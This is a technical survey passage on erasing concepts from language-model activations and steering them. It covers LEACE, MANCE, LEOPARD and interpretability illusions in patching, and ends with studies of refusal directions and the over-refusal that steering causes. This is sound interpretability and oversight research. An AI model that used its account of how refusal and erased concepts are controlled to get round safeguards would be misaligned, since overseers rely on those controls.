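Suppose two equally common classes differ by $d = (1, 1)$, and Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second. Before any removal, the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.79.

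| Removal | Average squared change | AUROC of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the difference in means | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| LEACE | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| Ablate the probe's direction $v$ | 1.5 | 0.60 |

Ablating the probe's own direction changes the activations least but doesn't fully remove the concept, because the class means still differ afterwards. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats. The example also shows that a second probe can succeed after the first probe's direction is removed, even when the classes differ along only one line. A second probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a concept takes up two dimensions, unless the first removal was along the difference in means.

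### Equal means can hide a perfect signal

Suppose half the examples of one class have a reading of +1 along some direction and the other half have −1, while every example of the other class has a reading of 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But the squared reading is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, which separates them perfectly. Ablating this direction alone would delete the signal, but a method that compares only averages can't find that direction.

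The guarantee against linear readers covers convex losses, but not every cut-off on a linear score. In this example, flagging readings above 0.5 catches half of the first class with no false alarms. If the classes are equally common, this linear rule is 75% accurate, although a logistic regression would learn nothing.

The next simplest quantity to compare is the spread of each class. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines LEACE with a removal step called *CovMatch*, which computes the covariance matrix of each class and removes the two directions along which the matrices differ most. In the example above, the variance is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, so CovMatch would find the direction that LEACE misses.

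### How much non-linear readers recover

Avitan and colleagues provide the broadest measurements for language models. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and removed three concepts from each, giving 39 settings. Two of the concepts, sycophancy and whether a response was safe, are relevant to safety. The third was the gender of the person in a short biography.

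After each removal, they trained a new small neural network to recover the concept. *Leakage* is how many percentage points more accurate this network is than always guessing the more common class. They measured damage as the loss of accuracy on a second concept that should survive: answer preference when removing sycophancy, profession when removing gender, and helpfulness when removing safety.

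Their own method, MANCE, doesn't remove a fixed subspace. It edits each activation in small steps, as follows:

1. Train a small neural network to detect the concept, and find the direction in which its output changes fastest at this activation.
2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations, and compute the main directions along which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies in the span of these local directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
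4. Remove some of the activation's component along the result, moving it by no more than a set fraction of its average distance to its neighbours.
5. Repeat, retraining the network every eight rounds.

The limits in steps 3 and 4 are meant to keep edited activations similar to ones the model produces naturally. MANCE++ first runs LEACE and CovMatch, which together remove at most three dimensions. In the table, "unconstrained" means MANCE++ without the two limits.

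| Method | Settings with at most 1 point of damage | Leakage in those settings | Leakage with up to 10 points of damage | Settings at chance with up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 38 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 38 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 8 of 39 |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 30 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 16 of 39 |
| Unconstrained | 20 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 12 of 33 |
| MANCE++ | 33 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 35 of 39 |

Removing one direction with LEACE leaves a lot that a non-linear reader can still find. Removing up to two more dimensions halves the leakage, but fewer settings stay within one point of damage (30 instead of 38). Each average covers only the settings within the damage limit, so average leakage can rise when a looser limit lets in harder settings.

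The unconstrained version did much worse than MANCE++, so how an edit moves the activations seems to matter a great deal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the local directions, because the unconstrained version also replaces the separate cap for each activation with one step size for all of them.

The three concepts differed widely in how hard they were to remove. Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods, leaving nothing for MANCE to add. But LEACE came within half a point of chance in only five settings across all three concepts, fewer than the 13 that involved sycophancy, so "solved" must allow for slight leakage. For safety, MANCE++ reached chance in 11 of the 13 models with at most one point of damage. Gender was hardest because it correlates strongly with profession. MANCE++ reached chance in only 3 models when allowed one point of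 damage, and in 12 when allowed five. Obliviator, the strongest earlier non-linear method, reached chance in none under either limit.

These figures measure what a classifier can read from edited activations, not how a model behaves when it runs on them. They also rely on one kind of classifier and one surviving concept per setting, so a stronger classifier might recover more of the removed concept, and damage to anything else would go unnoticed. MANCE is slow, which is another obstacle to using it on a running model. Removing gender took about eight minutes on a modern GPU, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. About half of the eight minutes went into recomputing the local directions in every round, and Avitan and colleagues expect a better implementation to be several times faster.

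### Choosing the number of dimensions

An overseer who prefers a fixed subspace can learn one that also hides the concept from non-linear readers. The method LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, takes the number of dimensions to keep as a setting and learns which ones. Its loss is

$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I \rVert_F^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

where the columns of $U$ span the subspace to keep. The first term pushes those columns to be perpendicular unit vectors. The second, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, measures how different the classes' whole distributions are after projection. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each class and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs from different classes, with similarity falling off as $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$.

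With $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.57 within the class at ±1, 1 within the class at 0, and 0.61 between the two classes. The squared discrepancy is $0.57 + 1 - 2 \times 0.61 = 0.35$, even though the classes have the same mean. It falls to zero only when the projection removes the direction along which the classes differ.

Because the loss doesn't explicitly force the means to agree, a second version first removes the LEACE directions by perpendicular projection and then learns the rest. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no number of dimensions is best in general, because keeping fewer hides the concept better but loses more of the other information. Their tests covered gender in word vectors and biographies, and dialect in tweets, and they report that classifiers trained afterwards were fairer and only moderately less accurate. LEOPARD assumes that a single subspace contains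 all the information about the concept. This would hold for the weekday circle but may fail for a concept whose direction depends on the context.

### When removing one direction costs more than removing two

Damage also depends on which directions are removed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in image models, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The aim was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the images useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The two are closely linked, since about 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

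Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs is 1 when the lung has collapsed and 0 when it hasn't. The average score is 0.77 higher for images with a tube than for images without one, because more of those lungs have collapsed. Under linear guardedness, the two averages must be equal. If the score still separates the two diagnoses by 1 within each group, it has to be 0.77 lower for every image with a tube. An image with both a tube and a collapsed lung then scores 0.23, barely more than the 0 for an image with neither.

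He and colleagues prove in general that if the concept to hide correlates with a property that should stay linearly readable, no edit can hide the concept linearly both in the whole population and among examples that share the property. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, hides the tube only among images with the same diagnosis. It removes up to two directions, one for each diagnosis, and leaves intact the link between tubes and collapsed lungs. The table gives AUROCs for activations from a model trained on X-rays.

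| Reader | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Removing one direction reduced the linear probe's performance by 0.176, while removing two reduced it by only 0.042 and left no more leakage than removing one. The neural network's performance fell little in either case, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. A language model's later layers are also non-linear, but they have learned to process activations in a particular format, so their performance could fall more than that of a network trained from scratch on the edited activations.

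The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the linear probe's loss was lower with TC-LEACE than with LEACE mainly for the most strongly associated pairs, and slightly higher for the weakest. Leakage to neural networks was high throughout. After LEACE, they reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 on new images, while linear readers reached only 0.54 to 0.55.

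He and colleagues tested only images, but the proof also applies to text. If most harmful requests in a dataset concern chemistry, removing "harmful" with LEACE should make it harder for a linear probe to recognise harmful chemistry requests as chemistry. The guarantee is exact only for the examples used to compute the removal. On new data, the squared difference between the means grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. With 4,096-dimensional activations and a few hundred examples of deception, linear leakage could be substantial too.

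### Interventions that work through an unused pathway

A removal can also change behaviour without removing anything the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that turns a number $x$ into the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output comes from the third coordinate. The first also varies with $x$ but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

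They studied *patching*, which replaces an activation's reading along a direction with the reading from another input. Ablation, which replaces it with zero, has the same problem:

| Ablated | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(x, 0, x)$ | $x$ |
| Third axis | $(x, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| First axis | $(0, 0, x)$ | $x$ |
| Second axis | $(x, 0, x)$ | $x$ |
| Diagonal of the first two axes | $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ | 0 |
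| Plane of the first two axes | $(0, 0, x)$ | $x$ |

Ablating the diagonal changes the output exactly as ablating the true signal does, although ablating either axis alone has no effect. The first axis makes the reading along the diagonal vary with $x$, and subtracting that reading moves the value along the second axis away from zero, which cancels the signal. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. Ablating the whole plane, which contains the diagonal, has no effect.

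This doesn't make larger subspaces safe. An extra dimension helps only if it and the diagonal together span both coordinates that the diagonal combines. If the activation had a fourth coordinate that was always zero, the plane spanned by the diagonal and that coordinate would produce the same illusion.

To look for the effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it, "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the two names. The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, made the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They searched for one in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP and another in that layer's residual stream, the running total to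 which every component adds its output. The MLP is a small network inside the layer, and earlier research had found it unimportant for this task.

They then split each direction into a part that can affect later computation and a part that can't. In the MLP this split is exact, since the output weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. In the residual stream it is approximate and based on what three important attention heads read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

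| Patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unreadable part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes the test. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP activation has almost no effect. A search for 100-dimensional subspaces gave similar results. The effect of the MLP subspace fell from 62% to 17% when the researchers included both parts of each direction separately, while the effect in the residual stream stayed near 200%. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the search can succeed even in an MLP that has learned nothing about names.

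In one experiment, which was close to ablation, they approximated edits to a fact stored in a larger GPT-2 model by subtracting a multiple of each activation's component along one direction. This worked in a range of layers. When they used only the readable part of the direction, the effect almost disappeared.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that natural inputs nearly always make activations vary along some directions that later computation ignores, so a faithful direction can also have a large ignored component.

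They show this with the third axis of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its readable part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the whole axis gives an output of 5, but patching along the readable part alone gives 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer.

This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling the readable part to length one makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it weakens the objection instead. Their broader point still holds, because the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. The toy network's output depends on a single combination of the coordinates, so both directions have the same readable part and the test gives the same result for both. In GPT-2, the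 MLP's output weights read up to 768 dimensions, which makes the test more informative.

Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. If the correct name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, that would count as a reduction of about 50% even though no answer changed. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components usually share a task, so a partial shift from one of them is meaningful. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts came from a single pair of facts and so may not work for any others.

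The two groups mostly agree about what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching succeeded in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, and they admit that rotating the toy network's coordinates would swap the "true" and "illusory" directions. An overseer who only wants to stop a behaviour may not care which pathway the intervention uses, but an intervention that relies on a pathway the model does not normally use is poor evidence of where the model represents the concept. It may also stop working on inputs where the ignored coordinate no longer follows the real signal.

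### Controls for a subspace ablation

The usual control is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, which Dalili and Mahdavi included when they removed months and weekdays from Mistral 7B. This control is weak because a random eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains, on average, only 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so ablating it hardly changes anything. A fairer comparison is a subspace that removes as much of the activation as the tested one, such as one drawn at random from the directions of greatest variance, or the subspace of an unrelated concept.

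Comparison with random subspaces also can't rule out an unused pathway, because a search can find a rare combination of directions that a random draw would almost never hit. The experiment with random MLP weights suggests a better control, running the same search where it should fail, for instance with shuffled labels. If the search still finds a subspace that changes behaviour, success with the real labels is weak evidence that the model normally uses the subspace it finds. Inside an MLP, the overseer can also check whether the effect remains without the unreadable part. Limits like those in MANCE should help too. In the toy network, natural activations never vary along the second axis, so an edit confined to the directions in which they do vary couldn't activate it.

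Testing whether the extra dimensions are necessary requires comparing the subspace with the best single direction, which for a two-valued concept is given by LEACE or the difference in means. Both comparisons need a newly trained non-linear probe and fresh examples, because a linear probe tested on the examples used to compute LEACE has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction.

The reader should also be tested within groups that share any correlated property, because a score over all inputs can hide information that remains in the activations. In the X-ray study, readers of the activations after LEACE still predicted chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis can't help. Over all images, a reader reached only 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone.

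Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much removing one concept damages any chosen list of other concepts. They score each concept by how much a probe improves on a constant guess, remove the target with LEACE, and compute the fraction of every other concept's score that is lost. They also found that first editing the representation to separate the unwanted concept from the task raised existing removal methods' accuracy on the worst-served group of examples by about 22 points on average, at similar leakage. An overseer could apply the same damage measure after removing one dimension, then two, then more, and stop when removing another would add more damage than it would reduce leakage.

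## Steering along a direction, within a subspace or along a curve

Steering has to set a concept to the value the overseer wants, whereas ablation only has to remove the concept. If the concept has many values, like the day of the week, the path steering takes to the right value can also matter.

### Adding a vector or setting a position

Suppose again that the seven weekdays lie on a unit circle, and an overseer wants to change Tuesday to Friday. The simplest method is to add the difference between the two days' positions as a fixed vector. This moves an activation that starts at Tuesday exactly to Friday, but activations that start at other days don't land on Friday.

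Subspace methods first read the activation's position in the plane and then change it. One option is to rotate the reading by three-sevenths of a turn, which moves every day forward by three. Another is to replace the position with Friday's:

$$h' = h + U(c - U^\top h),$$

where the columns of $U$ span the plane and $c$ holds Friday's two coordinates. The rest of the activation stays the same. The table gives the nearest day after each change. Strength is the distance from the centre, which is 1 for a normal activation.

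| Starting day | Add the Tuesday-to-Friday vector | Rotate by three days | Set the position to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Friday, strength 1.0 | Friday | Friday |
| Wednesday | Friday, strength 1.8 | Saturday | Friday |
| Friday | Friday, strength 2.9 | Monday | Friday |
| Sunday | Saturday, strength 2.2 | Wednesday | Friday |

If the starting day varies, a longer vector pointing straight at Friday works better. Once its length reaches 2.3, every day ends up closest to Friday. But the steered activations then range in strength from about 1.5 to 3.3, and later layers may respond badly to values so far outside the normal range. Setting the position within the plane directly avoids this, provided the overseer knows the plane.

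### The path between two values

An overseer who only wants to steer a model to Friday can ignore the path, since a straight path and a curved one end at the same point. The path matters when the overseer wants an intermediate value, or wants the model to respond gradually to gradual changes in a setting.

Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart, so the straight path between them cuts across the circle. Its midpoint is 22% of the radius from the center ($\cos 77° \approx 0.22$). The arc stays at full radius and passes through Wednesday and Thursday.

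On a perfectly flat circle, the straight path passes through the angles of Wednesday and Thursday, but quickly and with a weak signal. One of those two days is the nearest by angle on only 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the arc. At the midpoint of the straight path, the reading is 0.20 along Wednesday's direction and 0.05 along Tuesday's, compared with 0.90 and 0.22 at the midpoint of the arc. A little interference from other features could therefore change the answer on the straight path but probably not on the arc.

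### Following a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sets of questions, about weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and ages. The sets ranged from 48 questions about letters to 909 about ages.

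To fit a curve, they reduced the activations at the last token of layer 28 to their top 64 principal components. They averaged these activations over all questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point per answer. They then drew a curve through these points using a *cubic spline*, which joins short polynomial pieces smoothly. The curve was closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

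They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, they measured distance as

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert_2,$$

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the curve in activation space reflects how the model behaves, two answers that are far apart along it should also be far apart along the output curve. The table shows the correlation between distances along the output curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

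| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The method probably accounts for much of this agreement, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so the distance from age 20 to age 60 is the sum of forty one-year steps on each. Even randomly scattered points, joined in order of age, would give distances roughly proportional to the difference in age.

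In the steering experiment, the researchers took up to 50 pairs of answers per task and moved the activation from one answer's point to the other's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, averaging the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from each answer to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

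To put a number on this, they measured how far each steered output was from the closest point $q$ on the output curve, using

$$d_{BC}(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i},$$

and added up these distances along the path. If the natural output puts all its probability on Wednesday, a steered output with 90% on Wednesday is at a distance of 0.05, and one with 50% is at 0.35. Lower totals mean more natural behaviour. The total for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across the four tasks, the curve's total was 2.6 to 3.0 times lower.

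The comparison gives the curve an advantage unrelated to its shape. The researchers replaced the whole activation at each step on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the straight path's unnatural outputs may therefore come from losing that other information. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer baseline. The straight path also differs from ordinary steering, which adds a vector to the prompt's own activation.

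A second experiment ran in the opposite direction and avoids some of these problems. The researchers started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search began from a straight line, and nothing in it rewarded staying close to the fitted activation curve. For weekdays, the fitted curve explained 77% of the resulting path's variance, compared with 42% for a straight path. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. Natural outputs therefore seem to require curved paths, although the match for ages is loose.

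The method also works for features with two coordinates. The researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model long random walks over the grid, written as lists of nouns. The model learned to predict neighbouring squares, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate moved the predictions up or down the grid with almost no horizontal change, and steering along the other moved them sideways. An overseer who wants to adjust two properties separately needs this kind of control.

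A weekday test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, found a second dimension, related to the model's uncertainty. When the questions asked the model to add more days, it became less certain and the circle of answers shifted. The four circles, for different numbers of added days, together formed something like a cylinder. Steering around a circle changed the day, and the outputs were less certain on the circles for larger numbers.

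### Steering beliefs about numbers

Straight-line steering can also change something the overseer meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers could therefore use those probabilities to read off the mean and standard deviation the model had inferred, which they call its belief.

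They collected activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and the averages traced a smooth curve. They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to 500. To follow a straight path, they added part of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much larger. When they followed a spline through the averages, the spread stayed much closer to its original value. For comparison, an even mixture of the two end distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

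Steering with probes gave a similar result. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise each mean, with 87 to 99% accuracy depending on the layer. Steering with a fixed vector from the probe for 300 to the probe for 700 again distorted the distribution. Changing the vector gradually from each probe to the next kept the spread steady, but only between 300 and about 500. No single direction worked for steering across the whole range, even though the probes could detect each mean.

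A wide spread can occur naturally. When the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model's predictions seem to become less certain for a while when the evidence changes. The problem with straight-line steering is that it changed the spread when the aim was to change only the mean.

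Controlling both the mean and the standard deviation may take more than two separate curves. The researchers fitted one curve for each, then added the two shifts to predict the activations for new combinations. The predictions did not match the actual activations, so an overseer would need examples of many combinations. The study covers only numerical lists, where the model's belief is unusually easy to read from its output.

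### What fitting a curve requires

To fit a curve, the overseer needs the values the concept can take, their order, the value of each example, and whether the curve closes. Wurgaft and colleagues could recover the order of weekdays and months from the angles of the points, but they still had to specify a closed curve. Dates and ages come with this information, but there is no agreed list of values for deception or sycophancy, let alone an order.

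Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) relaxed some of these requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. Their method needs no label for each prompt and no decision about whether the curve closes, but it still needs a fixed list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday names. They trained an encoder that maps activations into a smaller space, where the straight-line distance between two activations matches the distance between the outputs they produce. A straight path in this smaller space corresponds to a curved path between the original activations.

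On the same four tasks, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as likely at the end of the method's path as with the better of the two older methods. The method's paths were 12 times as natural for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. The gains also depended on using the full activation instead of 64 principal components. Oozeer and colleagues' data for each task come from a few hundred facts, each in about 21 wordings. They treat the curve as an approximation that makes steering smoother, and don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists.

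Training can also determine how the change depends on the context. *MetaSteer*, by Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), adds small trained adjustments to the weights of the attention layers. The researchers trained these adjustments on pairs of better and worse responses for many concepts, then tested them on new concepts. The same adjustment shifts activations differently in different contexts, so the method doesn't assume that the shift follows a direction or a curve.

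On one steering benchmark, MetaSteer scored 1.55 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting. On a personality benchmark, it scored 4.93, about the same as the best earlier method (4.95). The researchers also compared its average shift with an ordinary steering vector for each concept, and found that the agreement varied. They caution that even where agreement is low, some other fixed direction might work as well. Still, the variation is a reason to test the single-direction assumption separately for each concept.

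### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal is the safety behaviour that researchers have studied most in this way. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal, and that moving a model's activations along it makes the model decline more requests. Their evidence came from harmful requests, but models also decline requests because they lack an ability or don't understand the question.

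Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: "unsupported" requests, such as translating an audio file, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Two more cover incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer. The last is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request that sounds harmful.

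The researchers computed one direction for each kind. In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were the closest, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had a similarity of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. The kinds may be less alike than the similarities suggest, since most of the directions share the same baseline of harmless prompts.

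The directions might also differ because the prompts are about different subjects. To test this, the researchers rewrote each direction's prompts to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusing. They then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited its limits rose from 6 to 26. Four of the six kinds of rewriting shifted the reasons as intended, so subject matter probably doesn't fully explain the differences between directions.

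### One trade-off, different wording

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations to make the models refuse more. They tested 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At high strength, all 11 directions had nearly the same effect on Gemma, which refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. A model that refuses almost everything is no safer in any useful sense, and refusal rates near 100% leave little room for the directions to differ.

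The researchers acknowledge this and show that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength. The table gives the share of prompts that Gemma refused.

| Direction | Harmful, strength 30 | Harmless, strength 30 | Harmful, strength 60 | Harmless, strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 38% | 94% | 47% |
| Humanizing requests | 95% | 38% | 100% | 66% |
| General safety | 97% | 59% | 100% | 99% |
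| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Directions for safety refusals take effect at lower strengths than those for incomplete or humanizing requests. Much of the difference disappears if one compares them at equal effect instead of equal strength. For example, the humanizing direction at strength 60 gives about the same two rates as the crime direction at strength 30. But the directions aren't fully interchangeable. At strength 30, the professional-advice direction causes many more needless refusals than the crime direction, with no gain on harmful prompts.

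Comparisons with the unsteered models need more care. The researchers chose the prompts so that each model had originally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. But in the Llama results, the model refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones at a steering strength of zero. Some of the original responses were evidently unstable, so part of any change from 50% may not be due to steering.

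The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. A language model sorted 25 steered responses per direction by stated reason. In Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported directions produced only refusals that cited the model's limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the responses treated the request as unclear, even though the prompts were clear and harmful. The safety directions mostly produced ethical or legal objections. In the other two models, the stated reasons matched the directions less closely, and the humanizing direction most often led to safety objections.

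The researchers used existing SAEs to see what the directions have in common. For each kind of refusal, they ranked latents by how much more often they fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. In each of three Gemma layers, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. The other latents in each list were specific to one or a few kinds, such as refusals of requests for exact predictions or for drawings. A list of 1,000 is long for activations read at a single token, so some of the shared latents may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

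Steering with the average direction of the ten top-ranked latents supports the idea of a shared core. In Gemma, it raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts for every kind, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. It was less dependable in Llama, where the latents for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

### How many dimensions control refusal

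Other researchers have found cones of directions that influence refusal, and their work shows that orthogonal directions need not act independently. For example, a later neuron might fire only if the readings along two orthogonal directions add up to more than 1. Raising one reading from 0 to 0.6 while the other stays at 0 would have no effect, but raising both to 0.6 would make the neuron fire. Counting the orthogonal directions that affect a behaviour therefore doesn't show how many separate controls the behaviour has.

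In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's *steering dimensionality* as the smallest number of dimensions that lets an overseer reliably strengthen and weaken it. Each extra dimension should improve control up to that number and add little beyond it. They counted a response as a success only if it was also coherent.

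They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One dimension was enough to control safety refusals in both models. They found candidate subspaces with three different methods, and each produced a direction that worked, so several different directions can provide this control. This fits the results of Joad and colleagues.

The results differed for refusal in general, where the model was instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control, and the directions for safety refusals did not fully cover these refusals. In the smaller model, interventions in three or more dimensions also began to make the responses incoherent.

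The contrast between one dimension and more than five may overstate the difference between the two kinds of refusal. The researchers compared harmful with harmless prompts for safety refusals, but compared refusing with helpful responses to the same prompt for general refusals, so the methods differed as well as the behaviour. A model that refuses because of an instruction may also rely on its general ability to follow instructions, which could take up many dimensions. The failure with five dimensions shows only that these particular subspaces were inadequate, and a better search might find a smaller one that works.

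The tests that strengthened refusal also can't show that a behaviour needs several dimensions, because the researchers chose one set of coefficients on validation prompts and applied it to every test prompt. Using the same coefficients every time amounts to steering along one direction, so a larger subspace only gave the researchers more directions to choose from.

### Why control can be simpler than representation

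Different directions can have the same effect on refusal, as in this simplified linear example. Suppose later layers compute a score $g^\top h$ and the model refuses when the score is above a threshold. Adding a unit vector $v$ to $h$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score by $\alpha\, g^\top v$. Only the part of $v$ along $g$ affects whether the model refuses, though the rest can change the wording or the stated reason.

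Let $g$ be the first axis, and take the directions $(0.7, 0.71, 0)$ and $(0.7, 0, 0.71)$. Both raise the refusal score by 0.7 per unit of strength, but their cosine similarity is only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, about what Joad and colleagues found for a typical pair. Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore compatible with a large shared component. The nearly perpendicular pair fits this explanation less well. Either its two directions share a component along $g$ and their other parts point in partly opposite directions, or they act through different routes.

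The same model explains why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. Adding a fixed vector raises every prompt's score by the same amount, which keeps the ranking of prompts the same and has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold. Suppose scores average 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the language model refuses above 0. It then refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones. Adding 1 to every score raises these rates to 98% and 50%, and adding 3 raises them to almost 100% and 98%. In this model, no choice of direction can improve the trade-off, because all directions move the same threshold.

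An overseer who wants more refusals of harmful requests without more needless ones has to make the steering depend on the input. One way is to add the vector only when a monitor flags the request. Needless refusals then depend mainly on the monitor's false alarms, so the overseer still needs a good direction for detecting harmful requests. That direction may differ from the one for refusal. Joad and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Zhao and colleagues found that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

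Steering between weekdays is different because there are seven possible outcomes instead of two. A fixed direction pushes activations towards one point on the circle, and reaching any day at normal strength requires both coordinates. Steering to intermediate values has further requirements. In the number experiments, for example, the path had to bend to keep the spread constant.

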